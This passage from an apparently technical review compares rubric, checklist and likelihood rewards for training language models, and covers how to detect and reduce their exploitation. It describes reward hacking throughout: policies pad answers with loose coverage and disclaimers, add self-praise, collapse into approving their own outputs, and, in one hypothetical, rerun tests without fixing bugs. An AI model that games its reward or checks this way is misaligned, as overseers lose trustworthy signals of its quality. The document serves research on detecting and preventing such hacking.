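| Partial match to a compound criterion | Too few items | 3.1% | Names three signs of internal bleeding | Names one |
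| Treating the implicit as explicit | The claim is never made | 17.9% | States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | Calls ibuprofen "not ideal" for this patient |
| Treating the implicit as explicit | The support is missing | 16.6% | Explains why paracetamol is safer | Calls paracetamol safer, without a reason |
| Imprecise matching | A related concept | 8.3% | Suggests paracetamol | Suggests naproxen |
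| Imprecise matching | The right topic only | 21.1% | States that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding | Discusses bleeding as a side effect of warfarin |

Partial matches account for 36% of cases, implicit claims for about 35% and imprecise matching for 29%. The judges were instructed to require every part of a compound criterion, but they often gave credit when only some parts were met. *RubricHub* evidently contains many compound criteria despite its writing principles.

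The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed between subjects or during training. The policy is therefore unlikely to have found one particular flaw, unlike the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which exploited a flaw by answering with a lone "{". It more likely learned a general habit, such as touching loosely on many topics, which gives a lenient judge more chances to find a match.

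The shares are approximate because a missing reason could count as either a missing part or missing support, and because models did all the diagnosing and sorting.

### Better scores for worse responses

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad response. In one example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, and it earns full reward because the rubric checks only the name. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes.

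Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether training produces such responses. On 500 prompts, they compared the untrained model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel chose the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained policy when judging without it.

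For the comparison without a rubric, the panel saw each pair in both orders and rated both responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy covered more and did worse on everything else. Its responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

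The panel's instructions for this comparison were to count false claims and to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The panel also had to rate conciseness, as one of five qualities, before giving its overall score. These instructions favored short, accurate answers, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because false claims matter to a patient whatever the length of the answer.

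The untrained model also won the rubric-free comparison in the other three runs, though the overall rating fell less with a strong training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The trained policy came closest to parity in the science run with the strong judge, but still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

On HealthBench prompts, the conflict was milder. The rubric-free panel's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the two kinds of judging agreed on 58.5% of prompts without ties. The prompts are a more likely reason for the smaller fall than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues connect with the milder conflict. The policy had not trained on those rubrics and the panel did not see them, so they can't explain why the panel's rating fell less. On these prompts, the trained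 policy's responses were only 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's.

### Criteria that reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that this happens because rubrics mostly reward a response for containing things. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward content, disclaimers or a certain style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The last two rows of the table are absence-based.

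| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A clear style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
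| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The imbalance between rewards and penalties in a rubric is partly unavoidable. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer about warfarin, but not every false or irrelevant sentence that a policy might add. The policy can therefore raise its expected reward by adding sentences that might meet a criterion. A sentence with a one in five chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points adds 0.6 points on average, and it usually loses no points if it is false.

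The largest gains came on criteria that require little knowledge. Safety disclaimers carry 8.4% of the weight but account for about a fifth of the total improvement, because a policy can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer. Specific statements, which carry half the weight, improved much less.

Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual prompts through training. When a response met more presence-based criteria than usual for its prompt, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria was not correlated with length or the number of claims. The share of claims that were wrong hardly varied with presence-based scores, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

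These are correlations, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing each prompt with its own average controls for difficulty, but length, number of claims and rubric scores all rise during training, and any two rising quantities will correlate. Something else could also cause the longer responses, such as a judge that gives more credit to longer text. A proper test would train policies on rubrics that differ only in the proportion of criteria that check for the presence of something rather than its absence.

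The closest existing experiments neither support nor refute the explanation. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing pitfall criteria made no difference on HealthBench, and Li and colleagues found that adding negative criteria lowered the score. But HealthBench's own rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so it could miss an improvement in conciseness or relevance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests another possible cause, since combining the same criteria differently recovered part of the lost quality in its medical experiments.

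Nearly all of this evidence comes from models, which judged which credits were false, classified the criteria and chose the better responses. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, with different rubrics and with responses from GPT-4 models, so nobody has confirmed that doctors would also prefer the untrained model. They also ran each configuration only once, so the paper's confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. That variation matters most for small differences, such as the 0.31 points in science.

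### Planting known biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known one. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades a response against the rubric, and a second judge looks only for a chosen feature:

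reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the policy started to optimize for the bonus. They tried four features: particular words or phrases, a warm closing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed structure. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, with one feature per run.

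Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The policy did not learn to exploit the warm closing on VerInstruct or the fixed structure on HealthBench before training ended, perhaps because it rarely produced them there.

Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The scores in the first three rows of the table are from HealthBench, and the rest are from IFBench, another test of instruction following.

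| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step | Final score | Final score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrase | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular word | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
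| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature is more common in good or bad responses during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good responses and 10% of bad ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in bad responses.

On both datasets, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good responses, training on real quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy finds the bonus quickly. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad responses, so early training discouraged it.

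There were only six runs, and the ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. A policy can only be rewarded for what it writes, so it might take longer to discover a rare feature, whatever the ratio. For the phrase on HealthBench, hacking also started earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Every feature earns the same bonus, so the reward the policy gains from a feature depends on how easily it can produce it. When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time with the words, 99% with the warm closing and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the fixed structure. Structure was also the only feature that spread slowly after the policy had found it. Its frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, while the phrase on HealthBench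 went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps.

Self-praise took the longest to appear, but it led to the lowest final score on both datasets, well below the untrained model's 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. A run that looks fine after 400 steps can therefore still go badly wrong.

A general benchmark may not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a model picks the better of two responses, the VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and clearly above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus. The judge model may have favored responses with some of the same habits.

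CHERRL's biases are cruder than natural ones, because the bonus is worth half of full marks and the policy gets either all of it or none. The "clean" rubric score comes from a model, though two authors graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by only 0.095 on average. All the runs used one small policy.

Even so, CHERRL's results fit the safety disclaimers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Disclaimers are easy to write and common in good medical answers, so based on CHERRL we would expect a policy to find them early and use them heavily.

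### Checklists

There is little evidence on how policies exploit checklist rewards. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that some policies in early experiments wrote overviews instead of responses. Its main results come from training on fixed pairs, which left little room for reward hacking.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) also take their criteria from the user's instructions, and they describe the exploitation of certain criteria as a problem in training. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the policies produced artifacts and wordy self-evaluations that fooled the judge. The self-evaluations resemble the self-praise in CHERRL, except that nobody had planted a bonus for them.

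*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent could exploit a yes-or-no requirement about its behaviour. If the requirement is to try repeatedly to fix a bug, the agent could run the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measured result.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence because programs can check every constraint in its prompts, such as a length limit or a required keyword. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, a separate model judged the items, and the reward was the share of items met. The researchers used the programs only to measure the results. After 500 steps, the 7-billion-parameter policy's IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 84.2 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0 with GPT-OSS-120B.

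In a test before training, these judges marked about 28% of unmet requirements as met. Any exploitation of those errors evidently did not outweigh the policy's real progress.

Dash and colleagues also varied the checklist and the judge separately, which shows how much each kind of failure costs. These are IFEval scores after 200 steps:

| Reward | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated checklist, model as judge | 82.4 | 84.0 |
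| True constraints, model as judge | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| True constraints, checked by a program | 87.2 | 87.2 |

Flaws in the checklists caused a loss of 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the judges' mistakes caused a loss of 0.6 to 1.3. Both losses are small, but these constraints are unusually explicit, and a checklist for a medical question could leave out much more.

A policy can also exploit partial credit, even when the checklist is complete and the judge scores each item correctly. As with a rubric's weighted sum, the policy can earn points for the easy requirements and neglect the hard one, although the user asked for all of them.

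The worst result came when the policy served as its own judge. Training could then raise the reward by making the model a more lenient grader, without improving its responses. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", because the model ends up approving nearly every item. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps. When a fixed copy of the starting model judged instead, the score was still 73.8 after 200 steps, so this weak judge neither improved the policy nor caused a similar decline.

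## Reducing and detecting exploitation of rubric rewards

Most remedies for the exploitation of rubric rewards help with either judge error or incomplete rubrics, but not both.

### A better judge and its price

Using a stronger judge reduces judge error. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, about a fifth of new credits were false under the strong judge, compared with up to 65% under the weak one.

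The obstacle is cost, because the training judge has to grade every response. With 12,519 prompts, 16 responses to each and five epochs, one medical run needs about a million gradings. If each takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, grading the whole run would cost about $1,400 with GPT-4o-mini and about $32,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the prices listed in *Rubric Dropout*.

A mid-sized judge may be a good compromise. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel of frontier models almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B (within two percentage points). However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy against the 20B model.

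Another option is to fine-tune a judge on human verdicts. *AdvancedIF* does this in its training method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), and reports better results than with an off-the-shelf judge. But fine-tuning can make a judge more accurate without making it harder to exploit, as happened with Huang and colleagues' mathematics verifier. A short training run is therefore a better test of a new judge than its accuracy on fixed responses.

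A better judge doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete, as in the earlier example where no criterion covers a dangerous dose of paracetamol.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method that Yang and colleagues propose in *Rubric Armor*, searches for such gaps before training starts. It repeats five steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
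2. The judge grades the response. The attack continues only if the response gets full marks.
3. A separate model, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The judge grades the response again. If it now loses marks, a reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the valid old ones remain.

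The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In the warfarin example, the attacker might meet every criterion but also add the dangerous dose. The repair model could then write a criterion that states the maximum safe dose.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response is known. The table shows how often the better response got the higher score, with ties counting as half.

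| How the rubrics were written | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 70.1 |
| Best competing method | 74.0 |
| RubricArmor, with defects described but no response written | 71.7 |
| RubricArmor, with ordinary responses instead of attacks | 72.8 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1 |

Writing out the flawed response matters because it lets the other models check the defect. On one set, accuracy was 78.7% with the full method, 74.7% with the single prompt, and 69.1% when the attacker only described defects. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalize good responses. The full method barely lengthened the rubrics, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

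The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small policies on 2,000 chatbot prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.9 to 33.6. Rubrics written from a single prompt reached 30.2, and the best competing method reached 32.4.

This is good evidence that the rubrics improved, but only indirect evidence that they reduce hacking, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would continue training until the policy exploited ordinary rubrics, then check whether it took longer to exploit the repaired ones.

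RubricArmor mainly addresses incomplete rubrics. It may also reduce judge error, because an attack can succeed when the judge misses a defect, and the repair must then word the criterion so that the same judge catches it. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, the repaired rubrics raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 63.4% to 71.5%. But the method can only fix defects that the attacks expose, and if the model in step 3 wrongly confirms a defect, the mistake can end up in the rubric.

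### Penalties for known tricks

When policies fooled the judge with artifacts and wordy self-evaluations, He and colleagues added a fixed set of criteria that penalize such tricks. These criteria help reduce judge error because they make the judge check for text it might otherwise reward.

The full RIFL method raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on the *AdvancedIF* benchmark, where a response counts only if it meets every criterion. He and colleagues report that each component helped, but the gain also comes from the fine-tuned judge and a trained rubric generator.

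Penalties did not help in the studies by Gunjal et al. and Li et al. described earlier. In those studies, however, models had to predict which mistakes to penalize, whereas RIFL penalizes tricks that policies have used. Somebody has to notice each trick first. In the CHERRL experiments, self-praise rose sharply only after 460 steps or more, so a short trial run would have missed it.

Hacked responses tend to be long, but a length penalty may do little to improve them. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening the answers recovered almost none of the lost quality, while grouping the criteria recovered a third of it. In one example from that paper, the response advises calling 911 only after 2,165 characters, and a shorter response that left out this advice would be no better.

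### Ignoring random criteria at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. If opening each response with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies a criterion such as "well organized", the policy can earn that credit on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues make such shortcuts less dependable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step:

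dropout reward = weight of kept criteria that the response meets / weight of all kept criteria

The trainer draws a new selection of at least three criteria at every step. The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so dropout needs no extra judging. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

All responses to a prompt must be scored on the same selection of criteria, called the mask. For example, the good warfarin rubric from earlier has five criteria, worth 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 points. Two identical responses that meet only the first two criteria would get different scores under different masks. If one mask keeps the first, second and fifth criteria, the first response earns 10/12, or 0.83. If another keeps the second, third and fourth, the second response earns 5/11, or 0.45. In a group of two, GRPO would then give these responses advantages of 1 and −1, whereas with a shared mask both would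 get 0.

Yang and colleagues also explain why dropout might discourage shortcuts. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. Without dropout, both have the same lead. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 0 or 4, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. In general, with a dropout probability of f:

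average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

A response that depends on one criterion therefore gets a noisier signal, which slows learning. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not an established mechanism. If they are right, dropout could also slow useful learning, because a policy that learns to advise against ibuprofen may gain all its points on one criterion too. They suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but have not tested this.

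### What dropout achieves

Without dropout, the evaluation judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. The table shows the evaluation judge's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size (parameters) | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
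| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the two larger policies, the best setting gained 2 to 3 points in medicine and 5 to 7 in science. The full-rubric reward on the training prompts stayed about the same.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. By step 600, the largest science policy's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. At step 600, the training judge accepted 88% of the criteria for the dropout policy's responses, while the evaluation judge accepted 53%. When Yang and colleagues extended the runs to two full epochs, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead of those trained without it.

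Stopping at the right time matters more than dropout. Without dropout, the same science policy peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Choosing the best of 30 checkpoints inflates the peak a little, but not by 10 points. With dropout, the peak was only slightly higher, at 69.8%.

The medical gains from dropout may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The science gains are larger and more consistent.

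For the largest medical policy, dropout rates from 20% to 50% scored at least slightly higher than no dropout, while 60% scored lower (27.7%). Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group. This gave the lowest late score of any run (27.0%), perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. They used a simplified version of this weighting method, so the result may not apply to the original.

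Dropout mainly addresses judge error. In the largest science policy, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the evaluation judge rejected fell from 37% to 30% with dropout. Its effect may be limited because most false credits don't come from one shortcut. If a policy touches loosely on many topics and the judge is lenient about all of them, any selection of criteria will reward it. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion.

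### Dropping near-duplicates together

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another one rewards the same thing. One medical rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, has three criteria about the age after which the injury becomes rare. If the trainer drops each criterion independently with probability one half, the chance of dropping all three is only one in eight.

Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement they share disappears about half the time. Before training, a program converts each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and links criteria whose vectors are similar enough. It then splits oversized groups so that dropping one can't remove most of the rubric.

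At the same nominal rate of 50%, Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six of the paper's comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 in medicine. It also reduced over-crediting each time. The largest gain, 2.8 points, is again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but it depends on which runs are compared. The paper uses the later run of each method, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout 23.1%. In the earlier runs, independent dropout was ahead, 26.2% to 25.1%.

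### Other ways to change the reward during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested criterion dropout on creative writing. Compared with a fixed rubric, dropout raised the win rate against the untrained model from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

Their own method introduces criteria one at a time. When they trained policies on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the score on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. So they add a new criterion every 100 steps, give it half the total weight, and split the rest among the earlier ones. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the responses in pairs on each criterion.

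Policies trained this way kept improving for over 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence than an automated judgment. Most of the benefit in writing seems to come from the pairwise comparisons. Combined with a fixed rubric, these comparisons reached 69.6% on the first benchmark, while the staged criteria without comparisons reached only 55.7%, less than the fixed rubric alone. On HealthBench, however, the staged criteria accounted for most of the gain.

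The comparisons and changing weights make judge errors harder to exploit, but the method still depends on a list of criteria written in advance. The evolving rubrics of Rezaei and Shao and their colleagues, described earlier, address missing criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) also uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and their weights, while preserving the original rubric's requirements.

### Monitoring with a second judge

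An evaluation judge that is too expensive for training can still grade a small sample. In Yang and colleagues' setup, both judges grade responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps, using rubrics that share no criteria with the training rubrics. At the prices and token counts assumed above, grading 300 responses every 25 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $180 over a 475-step run, compared with $32,000 for using it as the training judge.

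The warning sign of exploitation is an evaluation score that levels off or falls while the training judge's score keeps rising. A constant gap between the two scores may only mean that one judge is stricter.

This comparison detects judge error but can miss problems with the rubric, because both judges grade against written criteria. To find those problems, the evaluation judge also needs to compare responses from the policy and the untrained model without seeing a rubric. That comparison revealed the drop in quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge runs.

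### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They place the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then measure how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and with only the question. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

gap = average of [log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)] / number of tokens in o

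Here x is the question, C is the rubric and o is a response written given the rubric. If o has an average log-probability per token of −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, from the question alone, what it would write given the rubric.

Likelihood rewards use the same kind of calculation to train a policy on a reference answer. Here it is used to audit a rubric reward. The gap is never part of the reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for manipulating it.

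The check works only if the responses written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the weak-judge runs, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout training. The policy's ordinary responses always scored at least 0.3 lower. In these runs, hacking doesn't seem to make the responses written with the rubric too poor to serve as a comparison.

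Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The turning points are more convincing evidence than these correlations. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end. Response length doesn't explain this, because it grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

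A trainer can therefore stop when the gap is closest to zero. In medical runs with the weak judge and three policy sizes, this rule gave the same stopping step as the panel's score for the two smaller policies and a stopping point 75 steps earlier for the largest. The panel's score was at most 0.13% below its best under this rule, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping was based on the training judge's score. The benefit was small because the panel's score declined only slightly in these runs, but it would be larger in a run with a steep decline.

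The gap helps with judge error but not with an incomplete rubric, because it is measured against a response written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

### Searching the training logs

A falling score shows that something is wrong, but not what the policy is doing to cause it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches for the cause in the training logs, which contain the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards. The agent compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, measures how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down when it began to spread.

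The agent was tested on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy learned to exploit a planted bias. It couldn't see the bonus separately from the rest of the reward. The table compares the agent with a simpler monitor that examines sampled steps one at a time. The ranges show how much the reference step depends on the thresholds that define hacking.

| Training data and rewarded feature | Hacking starts at step | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
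|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, particular phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, particular word | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimates all fall within the reference range or at most six steps before it. The simple monitor fails because a friendly closing looks harmless in any one response and becomes suspicious only when it appears in more and more responses. The agent costs about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found hacking in every run but was less accurate about when it started.

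These results probably overstate how well the agent would work as an early warning. It read the logs after training had finished, when the shortcut was already obvious in the late responses. All six runs contained hacking, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The planted biases also leave plain traces, such as a repeated phrase, whereas loose coverage of many topics would be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues tested only for judge bias, though the same search could also find habits that an incomplete rubric permits.

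### A monitoring routine

Together, these methods suggest the following routine:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts, preferably with rubrics from a different source. Record the untrained model's responses and their scores from both judges.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, save a checkpoint, have both judges grade new responses to these prompts, and record the average length. If a second judge is too expensive, track the self-internalization gap instead.
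3. Every few checks, have the evaluation judge compare the new responses with the untrained model's without a rubric, in both orders. Ask a person with knowledge of the subject to read a sample.
4. Pause training if the evaluation score or the gap stops improving for several checks while the training judge's score rises, or if the comparison without a rubric turns against the policy.
5. Compare early and late high-scoring responses to find the habit that has spread, and measure its frequency at the saved checkpoints to see when it began.
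6. Return to the best checkpoint before the decline. If the evaluation judge rejects credits that the training judge gave, change the judge or make the criteria more explicit. If both judges agree but the responses are worse, repair the rubric.
7. Resume training, and keep a separate set of prompts for the final evaluation, because the monitoring prompts have by then influenced the choice of checkpoint.

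## Choosing a reward and combining the two kinds

Few experiments have trained the same model on the same prompts with each kind of reward. In those experiments, the two kinds mostly give similar results, and which one does better depends on the task.

### Head-to-head experiments

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained three models with GRPO on 10,000 everyday prompts. One set of runs used RLPR's reward, which is based on the mean token probability of a reference answer. In another, GPT-4o-mini graded each response against a rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and IFEval.

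| Starting model | Before training | SFT, same prompts | RLPR | Rubric | SFT, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, base | 9.6 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, base | 11.6 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruct | 40.9 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 |

The rubric did better on all three models, but by less than a point. Most of its lead came from IFEval, where it was ahead by 2.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points. Neither reward did much better than SFT on the same prompts, and SFT on ten times as many prompts beat both. The comparison may be unfair to RLPR, because the paper gives a reasoning template only for its mathematics experiments. If the policy wrote no reasoning trace before its chat responses, there was little for RLPR to score.

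Each training step took 6.4% longer with RLPR and 6.1% longer with the rubric than with random rewards. The rubric also has judge fees, which would be about $110 for 80,000 responses at the prices and token counts assumed earlier.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewards on longer and more specialised tasks, using Qwen3-14B. The policy revised paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers, answered medical questions, or decided which of 17 statements a contract supports. For the rubric reward, GPT-5 wrote criteria from the reference answers, the trainer added new ones during training, and GPT-4o graded the responses. The first two columns give win rates against the untrained model, and the third gives an F1 score.

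| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 |
| Mean probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 |
| Rubric | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |

The rubric narrowly beat the mean probability on the two writing tasks but lost on contracts, where the answers follow a fixed format. The medical test favours the rubric because its judge picks the response that better satisfies a rubric. The rubric also won the revision test, even though the judge there picks the revision closer to an expert's, which should favour likelihood.

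*OPERA* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its experiments on open-ended reasoning, a rubric reward did significantly worse than a method that rewards low perplexity. The paper attributes this difference to the coarseness of a judge's grades.

Most other comparisons are indirect and can easily mislead. For example, Xu and colleagues' full method, described below, raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 44.9, while the unbiased rubric reward in the CHERRL experiments raised it from 42.8 to 47.4. These gains aren't directly comparable because the CHERRL policy trained on HealthBench conversations, while Xu and colleagues' policy trained on different medical questions. *Judging the Judges* found that changing only the judge, with the rubric fixed, also meaningfully affects the trained policy.

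Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared how long a model can train on each reward before its output quality falls, so a reward that gives a one-point lead after a short run could be the worse choice for a long one.

### The rewards side by side

| | Likelihood | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A good reference answer to every question | Weighted criteria for every prompt, from experts or a model | The instruction, from which a model extracts requirements |
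| Cost per response | One forward pass over the reference | One judge call, about 0.1 to 3 cents at the prices assumed earlier | One or more judge calls, and almost nothing for items a program can check |
| What is rewarded | A trace that makes the reference more probable | Weighted criteria that the judge accepts | Requirements that the judge or a program accepts |
| Main source of error | Differences in wording and style | Missing criteria and undeserved credit | Requirements that the checklist leaves out or misstates |
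| Typical exploit | Dropping the reasoning before long answers | Covering many topics loosely and adding disclaimers | Praising the response or meeting only the easy items |
| Earliest warning sign | Traces shrink, or the score without a trace catches up | A stronger judge's score levels off while the reward rises | The judge passes more and more items that a program fails |

### Weighting the words that depend on reasoning

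*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO) uses likelihood to rank traces and a rubric to reject bad groups. Its likelihood reward, R3, addresses the problem that a decisive word in a long reference has little influence on the reference's overall likelihood.

Xu and colleagues quantify this problem. Suppose one token's probability differs by δ between good and bad traces, while the other tokens vary independently with standard deviation σ₀. After averaging over t tokens, the decisive token's effect on the advantage is roughly:

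effect on the advantage ≈ δ / (σ₀√t)

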